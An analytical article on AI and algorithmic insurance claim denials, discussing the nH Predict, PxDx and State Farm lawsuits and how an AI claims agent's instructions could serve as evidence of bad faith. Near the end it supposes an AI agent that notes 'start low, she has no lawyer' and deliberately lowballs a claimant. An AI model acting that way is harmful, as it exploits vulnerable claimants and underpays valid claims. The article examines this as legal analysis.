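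Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure if people review only denials. Suppose software issues 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer reverses 40 of the wrong denials and 60 of the 900 correct ones. Total errors rise from 100 to 120, but the number of people wrongly denied falls from 100 to 60. Her mistakes cost the insurer money, and eventually its other customers too, but they cannot turn a valid payment into a denial. Someone who thinks a wrongful denial is worse than an overpayment could reasonably prefer to have the reviewer, even though the process is less accurate overall.

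An insurer can measure whether its reviewers catch errors by taking claims that experienced adjusters have independently found valid, attaching a machine-written denial to each, and mixing them into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers approve 90 of 100 such denials, the review is close to worthless, however long it takes. This test avoids the ambiguity of a low reversal rate because the insurer already knows the claims are valid.

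Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the software's, which reduces its influence on them. Florida's bill moved toward this approach by requiring independent analysis. But the insurer then pays for nearly all of an adjuster's usual work on every denial and loses much of the saving from automation.

### Software that may approve but not deny

Washington's law allows software to approve a request for care by itself but not to deny one as medically unnecessary. Lemonade reportedly follows a similar practice in property insurance, though no statute requires it to. Many health insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical questions.

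The rule is attractive because courts do not have to define good review for the claims that software approves. Claimants with simple, valid claims get paid quickly, and nobody loses a benefit without at least nominal human involvement. But the rule's fairness then depends entirely on how the insurer handles the claims that software does not approve.

When software approves some claims on its own, denials make up a larger share of the claims that people review. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, approves 800 and denies 200. If software alone handles 55% of the approvals, which is Lemonade's figure, it pays 440 claims and leaves 560 for people. Denials are then 20% of all claims but about 36% of the ones people see. A reviewer who learns this from experience will be more suspicious of each file she opens, even if it comes with no score or recommendation. Apart from the 55%, these numbers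 are invented, and Lemonade's actual share of denials may be quite different.

How the rule applies to partial payments depends on what counts as a denial. If the homeowner claims $8,000 for her floor and the agent immediately pays $5,000, the insurer could call that an approval. Florida's bill would have closed this gap by requiring a person to decide on any reduction or partial denial. The bill would still have been unclear if the homeowner had sent only photographs and the agent had estimated the damage at $5,000, because there would have been no higher figure to reduce. Its definition of an algorithm was also broad enough to include ordinary repair-estimating programs, so a strict reading could have required human analysis of many routine payments.

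Health laws have begun to address the same problem. From 2028, Illinois will require a person to make or review each decision to downcode a bill, which means replacing the provider's billing code with one that pays less. Software may still flag bills. The Colorado General Assembly's general AI law, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, counts a decision that "materially reduces" what a consumer receives as an adverse outcome. For property claims, an insurer could require a person to approve any offer from the agent that is lower than what the claimant or her contractor asked for. If she has not submitted an estimate, the insurer could have the agent invite her to do so.

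An agent that cannot deny a claim can still delay it by asking for another document. Iowa's 2026 law forbids using AI as the sole basis to "deny, delay, or downgrade" a request for medically necessary care, and Washington's law also covers delay, according to Becker's. The analysis of Florida's bill does not mention delay. Deadlines in claims regulations limit the problem in property insurance, but an agent could use most of California's 40 days on every claim it did not approve. The approve-only rule also causes unintended delays when an insurer sends all doubtful claims to human reviewers but hires too few of them. Insurers should therefore track how long valid claims wait when the software does not approve them.

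**Fraud referrals.** Sending a claim to fraud investigators is not a denial either, and Florida's bill did not cover it, but the consequences can be worse. By Gruenberg's account, he was prosecuted for arson after an adjuster made a remark to an investigator. In *Riley v. Travelers* (2019), which Schwarcz also cites, Connecticut's highest court upheld a $1.5 million jury verdict against an insurer for breach of contract and emotional distress. The insurer had accused a homeowner of trying to burn down his house, although a fire official had concluded that the fire was accidental.

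A referral based only on a score gives an investigator nothing specific to check. If the agent reports that a homeowner's flooring invoice predates the leak, the investigator can call the flooring company before anyone accuses her. An insurer that takes individual assessment seriously would require a specific reason like this for every referral and keep processing the rest of the claim while it investigates.

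## Lawsuits over automated denials

Judges have started to consider what insurers may leave to software, mostly in suits against health insurers. In the best known, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and the estates of patients sued in Minnesota's federal court in November 2023. Gene Lokken, of Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 and was having physical therapy by early July. His insurer, a UnitedHealth affiliate, then stopped covering his care, despite appeals on his behalf. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that outline but denies the plaintiffs' explanation that the prediction tool nH Predict took the place of his doctors.

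### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Patients who leave the hospital after a serious illness or injury often need nursing or therapy, called post-acute care, before they can manage at home. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages this care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and for other insurers. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy they will have there and how far they will recover. It also estimates the help they will need afterwards and their risk of returning to the hospital, and shows where similar patients went next.

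Suppose most patients like the woman with the broken hip left after 15 to 19 days, and the tool forecasts 17 days for her. The tool is predicting when she will leave, based on when other people left, rather than when she will stop needing care. Some of those people may have left because their insurer stopped paying, and the model would treat their stays as normal. The forecast can also become self-fulfilling. If her coverage ends on day 17, she will probably go home that day, and the prediction will look accurate in the records.

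UnitedHealth says the tool supports planning. Care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, can use the forecast to arrange home care or safety equipment in time for a patient's discharge. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators, who may approve care but not deny it. When a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 physicians reviews the records and decides under Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth says these physicians do not rely on nH Predict, and that coordinators stopped using it for any part of prior authorization in May 2023.

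UnitedHealth acknowledges one use of the forecast that could affect coverage. Coordinators use it to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies, although each coordinator chooses the final date. The company adds that Medicare requires periodic assessments. But the schedule matters even if no physician sees the forecast, because every review is a chance to end coverage. If each review carried a 10% chance of a mistaken denial, a patient reviewed three times would face a risk of about 27%. A tool that forecasts stays that are too short could therefore increase wrongful denials by prompting more reviews. Whether that happens at naviHealth depends on how closely its reviews follow the forecast dates, which its records should show.

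### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs describe a much more direct use of the forecast. According to Judge John Tunheim's summary in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth used it to decide how much care to cover, regardless of what the patient's doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. They also say the company knew the tool was inaccurate because most denials were reversed on appeal. When a patient won an appeal, they say, UnitedHealth quickly issued another denial.

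UnitedHealth denies all of this. According to Tunheim's opinion, the company denies "any use of nH Predict", but this may mean only that it denies using the tool to decide coverage, since the company now describes other uses in some detail.

A Senate investigation gave the plaintiffs some circumstantial support in October 2024. The staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare denied post-acute requests at about three times its overall denial rate, and Humana denied them at more than 16 times its own overall rate.

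naviHealth started managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' account. But the Senate figures count requests for care that had not begun, while the named plaintiffs' disputes are largely about stays already under way. The figures also don't show whether the extra denials were wrong, or whether software caused them. And 2020 may be an unusually low starting point, because many insurers relaxed prior authorization early in the pandemic.

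### Why the bad-faith claims failed

UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence, so he had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. He ruled in February 2025.

Tunheim started with the plaintiffs' unfinished appeals. Medicare patients normally cannot sue over benefits until they have completed four levels of appeal, which none of the plaintiffs had done. The first two levels are with an independent review organization, the third is before an administrative law judge, and the last is before the Medicare Appeals Council. The plaintiffs argued that they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions, not the decisions themselves, but Tunheim held that the requirement applied because their claims still arose from denials of benefits.

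The judge then excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals. Some patients had gone without care and got worse or died, and later payment could not undo that. Finishing the appeals also appeared futile. If UnitedHealth really answered each successful appeal with a new denial, and paid the few claims that reached the last stages, hardly anyone could get a final decision to take to court.

The plaintiffs did much worse on pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans "supersede any State law or regulation" except state rules on licensing and solvency. Until 2003, the federal standards displaced only inconsistent state laws. Tunheim concluded that the broader wording reaches judge-made law as well as statutes. He then asked whether each claim would regulate the same subject as a federal Medicare standard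 or frustrate that standard's purpose.

The bad-faith tort claim failed this test. To find UnitedHealth liable, the court would have to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. Federal regulations already govern what these plans cover and how they make coverage decisions. The claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes failed for the same reason.

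Tunheim considered saving the patients' statutory claims by treating the state laws as filling in details that federal law leaves open. He rejected this approach because the federal rule on individual assessment, which protects Medicare patients from decisions based on group data, is already more detailed than the state laws. Those laws would add only that insurers' standards must be reasonable.

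Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied covenant of good faith. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The court can decide whether the company kept that promise by reading the documents and establishing who made the decisions, without judging whether any denial was reasonable. Breach of the same implied covenant was a tort in *Gruenberg*, but Tunheim kept it here only as a contract claim. In June 2025 he refused to reconsider and clarified that both claims are limited to breaches of the plan documents' terms.

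This ruling allows the plaintiffs to try to prove that software replaced clinicians, but it does not establish that this happened or that anyone lost care they were entitled to. It also prevents the court from deciding whether relying on nH Predict was reasonable, which would be the central issue in a bad-faith case. The contract claim is a poor substitute because UnitedHealth would break its promise if an AI claims agent assessed every patient correctly but no clinician made the decisions, and might keep it if a physician carelessly ended every stay on the forecast date. An insurer could also weaken future claims by rewriting the promise. Patients would then have to rely on the federal requirement that a health professional review denials, and on Medicare's own appeals.

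None of this protects auto or home insurers, because the Medicare Act does not cover their policies. If the homeowner with the burst pipe sues over an automated denial, a court can still ask whether her insurer acted reasonably.

### The parallel case against Humana

Humana also uses nH Predict, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky reached a similar result in *Barrows v. Humana* in August 2025. One of the plaintiffs, Sharon Merkley, says she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal. Humana argued that its plan document was not a contract, and that regulators already police misleading statements in such documents. The court's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) notes that the document describes itself as "part of our contract with you".

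| Claim | *Lokken* | *Barrows* |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Implied covenant of good faith | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | Proceeds |
| Fraud | Not brought | Proceeds |
| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | Dismissed after plaintiffs conceded it |
| State unfair-practices laws | Dismissed | Dismissed, some by concession |

The Kentucky judge followed *Lokken* on the contract claims but let more of the case continue because the plaintiffs' main complaint was that they had paid premiums for individual assessment by medical professionals and received something cheaper. On that view, a member has lost money even if she never made a claim, and the court can measure her loss without reviewing any denial. In one sentence of the opinion, the judge calls the unjust-enrichment claim pre-empted, but the reasoning and final order both allow it.

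*Barrows* adds little on bad faith itself. The plaintiffs conceded that Medicare law pre-empts their bad-faith claim, so the judge did not have to decide whether it does.

A lawsuit over premiums can include many more people than one over denied care, but each person's claim is smaller. If the use of nH Predict reduced a plan's value by $5 a month, a member would be owed $60 a year. A patient who pays for her own nursing care after a wrongful denial can lose far more than that in a week.

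### Filed rates and the proposed class

The *Lokken* plaintiffs also want to recover overpaid premiums. In 2026 UnitedHealth found a new defence against that theory in the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has accepted. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS, and those bids determine their premiums.

*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the defence came too late. The plaintiffs had alleged overpayment since 2023, and UnitedHealth did not ask to add the defence until August 10, 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed it anyway at a hearing on September 1, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She did not decide whether the defence is valid. The plaintiffs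 cite a 2023 Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator, so the defence's success may depend largely on what UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict.

If the defence succeeds, the plaintiffs can still seek compensation for the broken promise in other ways. But losses from denied care vary by patient, and calculating them could require the court to examine the medical decisions that Tunheim said state law cannot reach.

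That would also make it harder for the named plaintiffs to get a class certified, which they need in order to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Their proposed class is people denied benefits "due to" UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict since November 2019. The parties could end up disputing whether the tool caused the denial separately for each member, and UnitedHealth argues that the claims are too individual to combine. The plaintiffs' best answer would be evidence of a company-wide practice, such as an instruction to end stays on the forecast date. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that Elkins ordered the company in March 2026 to produce a wide range of internal documents.

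In May 2026, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a December 31 deadline for the plaintiffs to request certification. Written arguments on that request were to continue into April 2027, and the case was to be ready for trial that December. These dates may have changed, because at the September hearing Elkins gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines.

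### The "90% error rate"

Many accounts of the case say that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate", a phrase that InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* attributes to the plaintiffs. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) pointed out that the claim was still circulating as breaking news in September 2026.

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth Group allege that over 90% of claim denials, and over 80% of prior authorization denials, are reversed when patients appeal. The company denies the allegation and says that part of it appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. That explanation is more plausible because the plaintiffs in *Barrows* also used a figure of over 90% against a different company.

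Even a reversal rate for UnitedHealth alone would leave out everyone who did not appeal, so it would not measure the error rate. The plaintiffs in a suit against Cigna say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Their source is a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, so the figure may be quite wrong for Medicare Advantage, but it shows how many people a reversal rate can leave out.

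Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal, and 18 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 18, if the insurer was right about everyone who did not appeal, to 9,998, if it was wrong about all of them. Even if 1,000 patients appealed and 800 won, the number could still be anywhere from 800 to 9,800.

The reversal rate on appeal could be too high or too low as an estimate for all denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make it too high. But patients who are very ill and have no family to help them may not appeal even when they would win. Some appeals also succeed because the patient sends records that the insurer never had, and in those cases the first decision may have been reasonable at the time.

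A random sample of all the denials, including those nobody appealed, would show roughly how many were wrong. Independent clinicians would review each patient's records as they stood on the day of the denial, without seeing the forecast or the insurer's decision. Mixing in some approved claims would keep them from guessing the decision. If the clinicians found that 60 of 400 sampled denials were wrong, the error rate would be about 15%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points. That is about 1,150 to 1,850 wrongful denials in 10,000, a much narrower range than 18 to 9,998.

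This would measure the insurer's denials, whoever or whatever made them. Testing whether nH Predict influenced them would also require comparing patients who have similar medical needs but different forecasts, perhaps because one is older or lives alone. If physicians decide without relying on the tool, patients with shorter and longer forecasts should lose coverage at about the same rate after the same number of days.

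The contract claim in *Lokken* concerns who made the decisions, so it does not depend on any error rate. The rate would matter more in an ordinary bad-faith case, as evidence of what the insurer knew.

### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna's PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") is much simpler than nH Predict, since it only flags bills whose treatment code is not on Cigna's list for the diagnosis. According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

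Cigna calls ProPublica's article misleading. The company says PxDx is an industry-standard check on common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and that it speeds up payments to doctors. It also says the check does not deny anyone care, because it happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna refuses the claim. Cigna adds that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". The claim about AI is reasonable, since comparing codes with a list involves no model trained on past cases, but following a fixed list of rules is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

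A better argument for the system is that doctors can do their thinking in advance. A doctor who has established that a test is never useful for a certain diagnosis does not need to establish it again for every bill. The 1.2 seconds would then be the time it takes to apply a considered rule. But this works only if the rule has no exceptions or the billing codes show every exception. If something in the patient's history justifies the test, a doctor has to open the file to find it.

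Suzanne Kisting-Leung's claim looked like an automated denial. Her doctor sent her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and Cigna refused to pay the $198 bill, saying the scan was not medically necessary. She points out that Cigna's own policy treats this scan as necessary for women at increased risk. But a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company had not used PxDx to deny her claim or those of two other plaintiffs. The three plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, and Judge Dale Drozd ruled that they could not sue over PxDx (Hilton 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Policyholders usually cannot know which system handled their claims, so others could lose for the same reason.

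In his ruling of March 31, 2025, Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, but dismissed some other claims because they came too late. The plaintiffs have health plans through their employers, so they sued mainly under ERISA, the federal benefits law. Their plans said that "a Medical Director" would decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it met this term because its doctors control PxDx. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that reading so far from the plans' plain language that it was an abuse of Cigna's discretion.

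This is the clearest statement in these cases that a human signature is not enough. Drozd's reasoning still rests on the wording of the plans, as *Lokken* does, and he did not say how long a medical director must spend on a claim. His reasoning would apply to a claims agent that drafts denials for a doctor to approve unread. It is less clear how the reasoning would apply if the doctor read the agent's summary of the file before agreeing to the denial.

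By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were sharing witness interviews with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a Connecticut class action that was also over PxDx. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to request class certification, with arguments on the request running until March 2027. The court had already set the trial for November 30, 2027.

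### Extra scrutiny at State Farm

An insurer's software can also harm people whose claims it does not deny. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 over its handling of a claim on her house. She alleges that the fraud-screening software State Farm uses subjects Black customers' claims to more scrutiny, causing more paperwork and longer waits. Her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 Black and white homeowners in the Midwest with State Farm policies. Black respondents were 39% more likely to say they had to submit extra paperwork.

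Huskey sued under the Fair Housing Act rather than for bad faith. Under that federal law, a policy that looks neutral can be illegal if it harms one racial group more than others without sufficient justification. State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, but in September 2023 a federal judge in Chicago found one of her claims under the act plausible enough to proceed. As in *Lokken*, the judge was testing the allegations and made no finding about what the software does.

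The survey is evidence of different treatment but weak evidence that an algorithm causes it, because the two groups may have had different kinds of damage or dealt with different local offices. An analyst could learn more from State Farm's own records by comparing fraud scores for claims of the same type and size, then checking how many of the flagged claims turned out to be fraudulent. If investigators confirmed fraud in 10% of the flagged claims from white customers but only 4% of those from Black customers, that would suggest the software was flagging Black customers on weaker evidence.

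Bad-faith law is poorly suited to a complaint like this. If State Farm asks a homeowner for two extra documents and then pays her in full, each request may look reasonable and her provable loss may be small. She could not tell from her own file whether State Farm asks other customers for fewer documents.

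## Cost targets as evidence of bad faith

A policyholder's file seldom shows why an insurer treated her as it did. To prove a motive, her lawyers look for goals the company set for its staff, such as a ceiling on average payments or a bonus for closing claims cheaply. Courts have let juries hear such evidence since at least the 1980s. Their reasoning extends fairly naturally to the goals an insurer gives an AI claims agent.

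### State Farm's payment caps

In 1981 Curtis Campbell pulled out to pass on a Utah highway and forced an oncoming driver, Todd Ospital, onto the shoulder. Ospital hit another car and was killed, and the other driver was left disabled. Campbell's insurer, State Farm, could have settled within his $50,000 policy limit but went to trial, and the judgment came to $185,849, according to Proskauer's *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003). The lawyer State Farm had hired for Campbell and his wife then told them they might want to put for-sale signs on their property. State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the couple still sued it for bad faith.

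The trial judge split the case in two. In the first part, jurors heard only how State Farm had treated the Campbells, and they found bad faith. State Farm then argued that it had made an honest mistake that did not deserve punishment. The Campbells answered with evidence of a company program called Performance, Planning and Review.

Durham (2001), writing for the Utah Supreme Court in *Campbell v. State Farm Mutual Auto Ins. Co.*, described a program that State Farm's highest executives started in 1979 to increase profits by setting fixed ceilings on claim payments. The company rewarded adjusters who paid less than claims were worth, and offices competed to lower their average payment. Employees altered files and lied to customers to meet the goals. In the Campbell case, a manager ordered an investigator to change a report that pointed to Campbell's fault and to add the false claim that Ospital,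 another driver, had been speeding to visit his pregnant girlfriend.

Jurors used the payment caps to decide whether State Farm had acted deliberately and how severely to punish it, but did not need them to find bad faith. The Utah court added that without evidence of the caps, the Campbells could not have proved the real cause of their harm.

Insurers objected that the evidence was far too broad. One trade association said much of it had no bearing on the Campbells' accident, according to Insurance Journal's *NAII Claims Utah Ruling Was Flawed* (2001). In its brief, the legal advocacy group WLF (2002) pointed to evidence about California earthquake claims and Florida hurricane coverage, and argued that state law specifically authorized most of the practices shown at trial.

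| Stage | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | $2.6 million | $145 million |
| Trial judge | $1 million | $25 million |
| Utah Supreme Court, 2001 | $1 million | $145 million |
| U.S. Supreme Court, 2003 | $1 million | Struck down and sent back to Utah |
| Utah Supreme Court, 2004 | $1 million | $9,018,780.75 |

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the $145 million award violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The majority called the case "neither close nor difficult", as FindLaw's *Utah Jury's $145 Million Punitive Damages Award Struck Down* (2003) reported. The Court objected that Utah had punished State Farm for its nationwide policies, including conduct that was lawful in the states where it happened. Conduct in other states could still help show that an insurer acted deliberately, but only if it was connected to the plaintiff's harm.

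The Court also limited the amount of punitive damages, which should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages. When compensatory damages are already substantial, due process may allow no more than an equal amount in punitive damages. A higher multiple may be acceptable when a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss.

State Farm read the decision as capping the award at about $1 million. Writing for the Utah court in *Campbell v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*, Nehring (2004) rejected that reading and set the award at nine times the Campbells' damages. He relied only on what State Farm had done to them in Utah, including the story about the girlfriend. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the new award that October (*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell*, 2004).

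A policyholder can still use a payment cap as evidence after this decision, but she has to connect it to her own claim. If her claim arose from a car accident in Utah, a cap imposed on the adjuster who handled it is much more relevant than a cap on earthquake payments in California.

### Savings goals and pay in Arizona

In Arizona, an insurer's payment goals can help prove bad faith. Kimberly Zilisch was a passenger in her fiancé's car when a teenage drag racer hit it, killing him and permanently injuring her. She collected $146,500 from the at-fault drivers' insurers and asked State Farm for the $100,000 limit of her own underinsured motorist coverage.

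In *Zilisch v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance* (Martone, 2000), two doctors told State Farm's adjuster within five weeks that Zilisch's eye condition was permanent, but the company took ten months to value the claim and make an offer. Between July and October 1992 it valued the claim at nothing, then $15,000 to $20,000, then $55,000 to $75,000, and the court said no new information explained the changes. State Farm offered $55,000 and would not go higher, although its own lawyer recommended $75,000. Arbitrators then awarded Zilisch $387,500, and State Farm paid its policy limit.

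Zilisch's evidence suggested that State Farm wanted the most profitable claims service in the industry and set arbitrary payment goals to achieve that. Raises and promotions depended on meeting those goals. A jury awarded her $460,000 in compensation and $540,000 in punitive damages, though the trial judge set aside the punitive award. An appeals court then ruled for State Farm on everything. It reasoned that the value of her injuries was fairly debatable, so the company's motives did not matter.

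The Arizona Supreme Court reversed that ruling and sent the remaining issues back to the appeals court. It held that Arizona insurers must handle even debatable claims reasonably, so they cannot make low offers in the hope that the policyholder will give in. Jurors could conclude from the payment goals, the pay scheme and the delay that State Farm had acted unreasonably and knew it. The delay was strong evidence by itself, so *Zilisch* does not establish that a savings goal is enough to prove bad faith without some sign that it affected the claim.

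The same evidence would help a policyholder much less in Iowa or Alabama. In those states, a cost target matters mainly when the insurer had no good reason for its decision and the dispute is over what the insurer knew or intended.

### How insurers could tune Colossus

State Farm's programs put pressure on adjusters. An insurer can also build a savings goal into the software that values claims, where adjusters may never notice it.

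In the 1990s, large American auto insurers began using a program called Colossus to value injury claims. An adjuster enters the injuries, the treatment and any lasting impairment. The program uses fixed rules to convert these entries into a severity score, then converts the score into a recommended dollar range. The conversion to dollars depends on how the insurer "tunes" the program, using a sample of claims with known or agreed values.

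Critics, including former claims employees, accused insurers of tuning Colossus to produce low valuations by leaving jury verdicts and larger settlements out of the sample. Suppose an insurer has ten past claims for similar neck injuries. Seven settled for $10,000 each, and three ended in $30,000 verdicts. The average is $16,000, but it falls to $10,000 if the insurer drops the verdicts. Every later claimant with that injury gets a lower offer, and the adjuster who makes it may honestly believe the computer is neutral. The insurer could reply that most claims settle, so verdicts are a poor guide to what a typical claim is worth. That is a good reason to consider giving verdicts less weight, but it doesn't justify choosing the sample for the savings it produces.

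In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle a multistate investigation of its use of the Colossus program. Allstate could keep using Colossus, but it had to tell claimants it might use it, use a uniform method to choose the claims for tuning it, and strengthen its oversight and auditing. The settlement did not determine what any injury was worth.

Training a claims agent on an insurer's past settlements creates the same problem. If those settlements were too low, the agent will learn to make low offers even if nobody gives it a target. Evidence of a savings goal would then be in the records of how developers chose the training data.

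### What UnitedHealth must hand over

Policyholders can rarely find such records without a court's help. In *Lokken*, the suit over UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict to forecast nursing-facility stays, Magistrate Judge Elkins ruled on seven categories of documents on March 9, 2026. Her order, *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), partly granted the plaintiffs' requests in nearly every category.

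| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Records on types of facility where the tool is not used; a broad request about accepted medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions, and who worked on it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
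| Acquisition and finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into nH Predict or other AI used on post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
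| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Staff who end coverage | Names of those involved in 300 class members' cases, and of everyone who trained staff to use the tool | Names for the rest of the proposed class |

Elkins decided only that these documents could be relevant. She did not find that UnitedHealth had misused the tool, and a judge could still keep some of the documents from a jury. But only contract claims remain in *Lokken*, and they depend on who made the decisions. If projected savings and staff incentives are relevant there, the argument for producing them is stronger in an ordinary bad-faith case, where the insurer's reasons are directly at issue.

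UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only physicians can deny coverage. Elkins disagreed and called the coordinators' records directly relevant. Because coordinators help schedule reviews, a goal set for them could affect a patient's coverage even if the physician has no goal. UnitedHealth Group also offered documents to show that it did not base medical directors' pay on how many requests they denied, but those documents would not address a complaint about the coordinators.

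STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that naviHealth had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict forecast. Elkins's order does not mention this target, but the plaintiffs had asked for any length-of-stay measures used to evaluate employees. The documents should therefore show whether the target existed and what happened to employees who missed it.

For the woman with the broken hip, whose forecast was 17 days, 1% is about four hours. A coordinator held to that margin for each patient would have almost no room for clinical judgment. A target for the average across her patients would be looser, but not by much. If she has 50 patients with 17-day forecasts, the allowance is 8.5 days out of a total of 850. One patient who needs ten extra days exceeds it, and the coordinator can then meet the target only if other patients leave earlier than forecast.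 An accurate forecast would not solve this, because even a good model misses individual stays by far more than four hours.

### An agent's instructions as evidence

An adjuster can ignore a savings goal, so jurors have to infer whether a particular adjuster ignored it. With an AI claims agent, the goal may be part of the system that handled the claim, and the insurer may have a written record of the goal.

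Suppose the homeowner with the burst pipe discovers that her insurer's agent was instructed to keep average water-damage payments below $6,000. Her lawyer would present this to a jury as a payment cap like State Farm's. If developers had trained the agent with a reward function that gave it points for every dollar it did not pay, the lawyer would compare that to the pay scheme in *Zilisch*. If managers approved a new version because average payments fell by 8% in tests, and nobody checked whether it underpaid valid claims, jurors could also infer that the managers put savings ahead of paying valid claims in full.

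The agent's logs are weaker evidence of the company's purpose. If the agent writes "start low, she has no lawyer" in its notes on a claimant, the note is good evidence of how the agent treated her, but no employee wrote it. The insurer could argue that the agent departed from its instructions. This defense is weaker if managers had seen many such notes and left the agent running.

It may also be easier to show that a target affected a particular claim when an AI agent handled it. In *Campbell*, experts had to argue from company documents and years of experience that the caps had led State Farm to refuse a settlement. With an agent, an expert could run the homeowner's file 100 times with the $6,000 instruction and 100 times without it. If the offers averaged $5,000 with the instruction and $8,000 without it, the homeowner would have the connection to her own harm that the Supreme Court required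 in 2003. If the averages were the same, the insurer would have a good defense. Neither side can run this test unless the insurer has kept the version of the agent that handled the claim.

Elkins refused to order UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's rules and source code, but she did order it to produce documents on the tool's goals. Her refusal is not a very convincing reason for an insurer to withhold its agent's instructions. Source code may show how a model turns a diagnosis into a number of days without showing what the company wanted from it, but instructions in plain English often state the goal directly. Another judge could see it differently, though, because Elkins was not dealing with a language-model agent.

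Insurers could respond by writing less down, but *Campbell* suggests this is risky. The Utah court treated State Farm's routine destruction of documents as one of the worst parts of its conduct. Having lawyers lead design reviews might keep some of the discussion confidential, but attorney-client privilege would not normally cover the instructions the agent ran on.

### Savings forecasts and payment targets

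Insurers are allowed to make money and control costs. UnitedHealth argued that pursuing profit does not by itself breach the implied duty of good faith, citing a Minnesota case that required an improper motive beyond profit. It added that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly because private plans could contain costs better than the government. This is a sound answer to the claim that a projected saving proves bad faith, since a company is unlikely to buy expensive software without expecting some benefit.

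Elkins's order partly reflects this distinction. She refused the request for UnitedHealth's overall profits but ordered the company to produce the savings it had projected on post-acute claims. A plan to save money on one type of claim might help explain why a patient's claim of that type was denied, while an insurer's general wish to make money does not.

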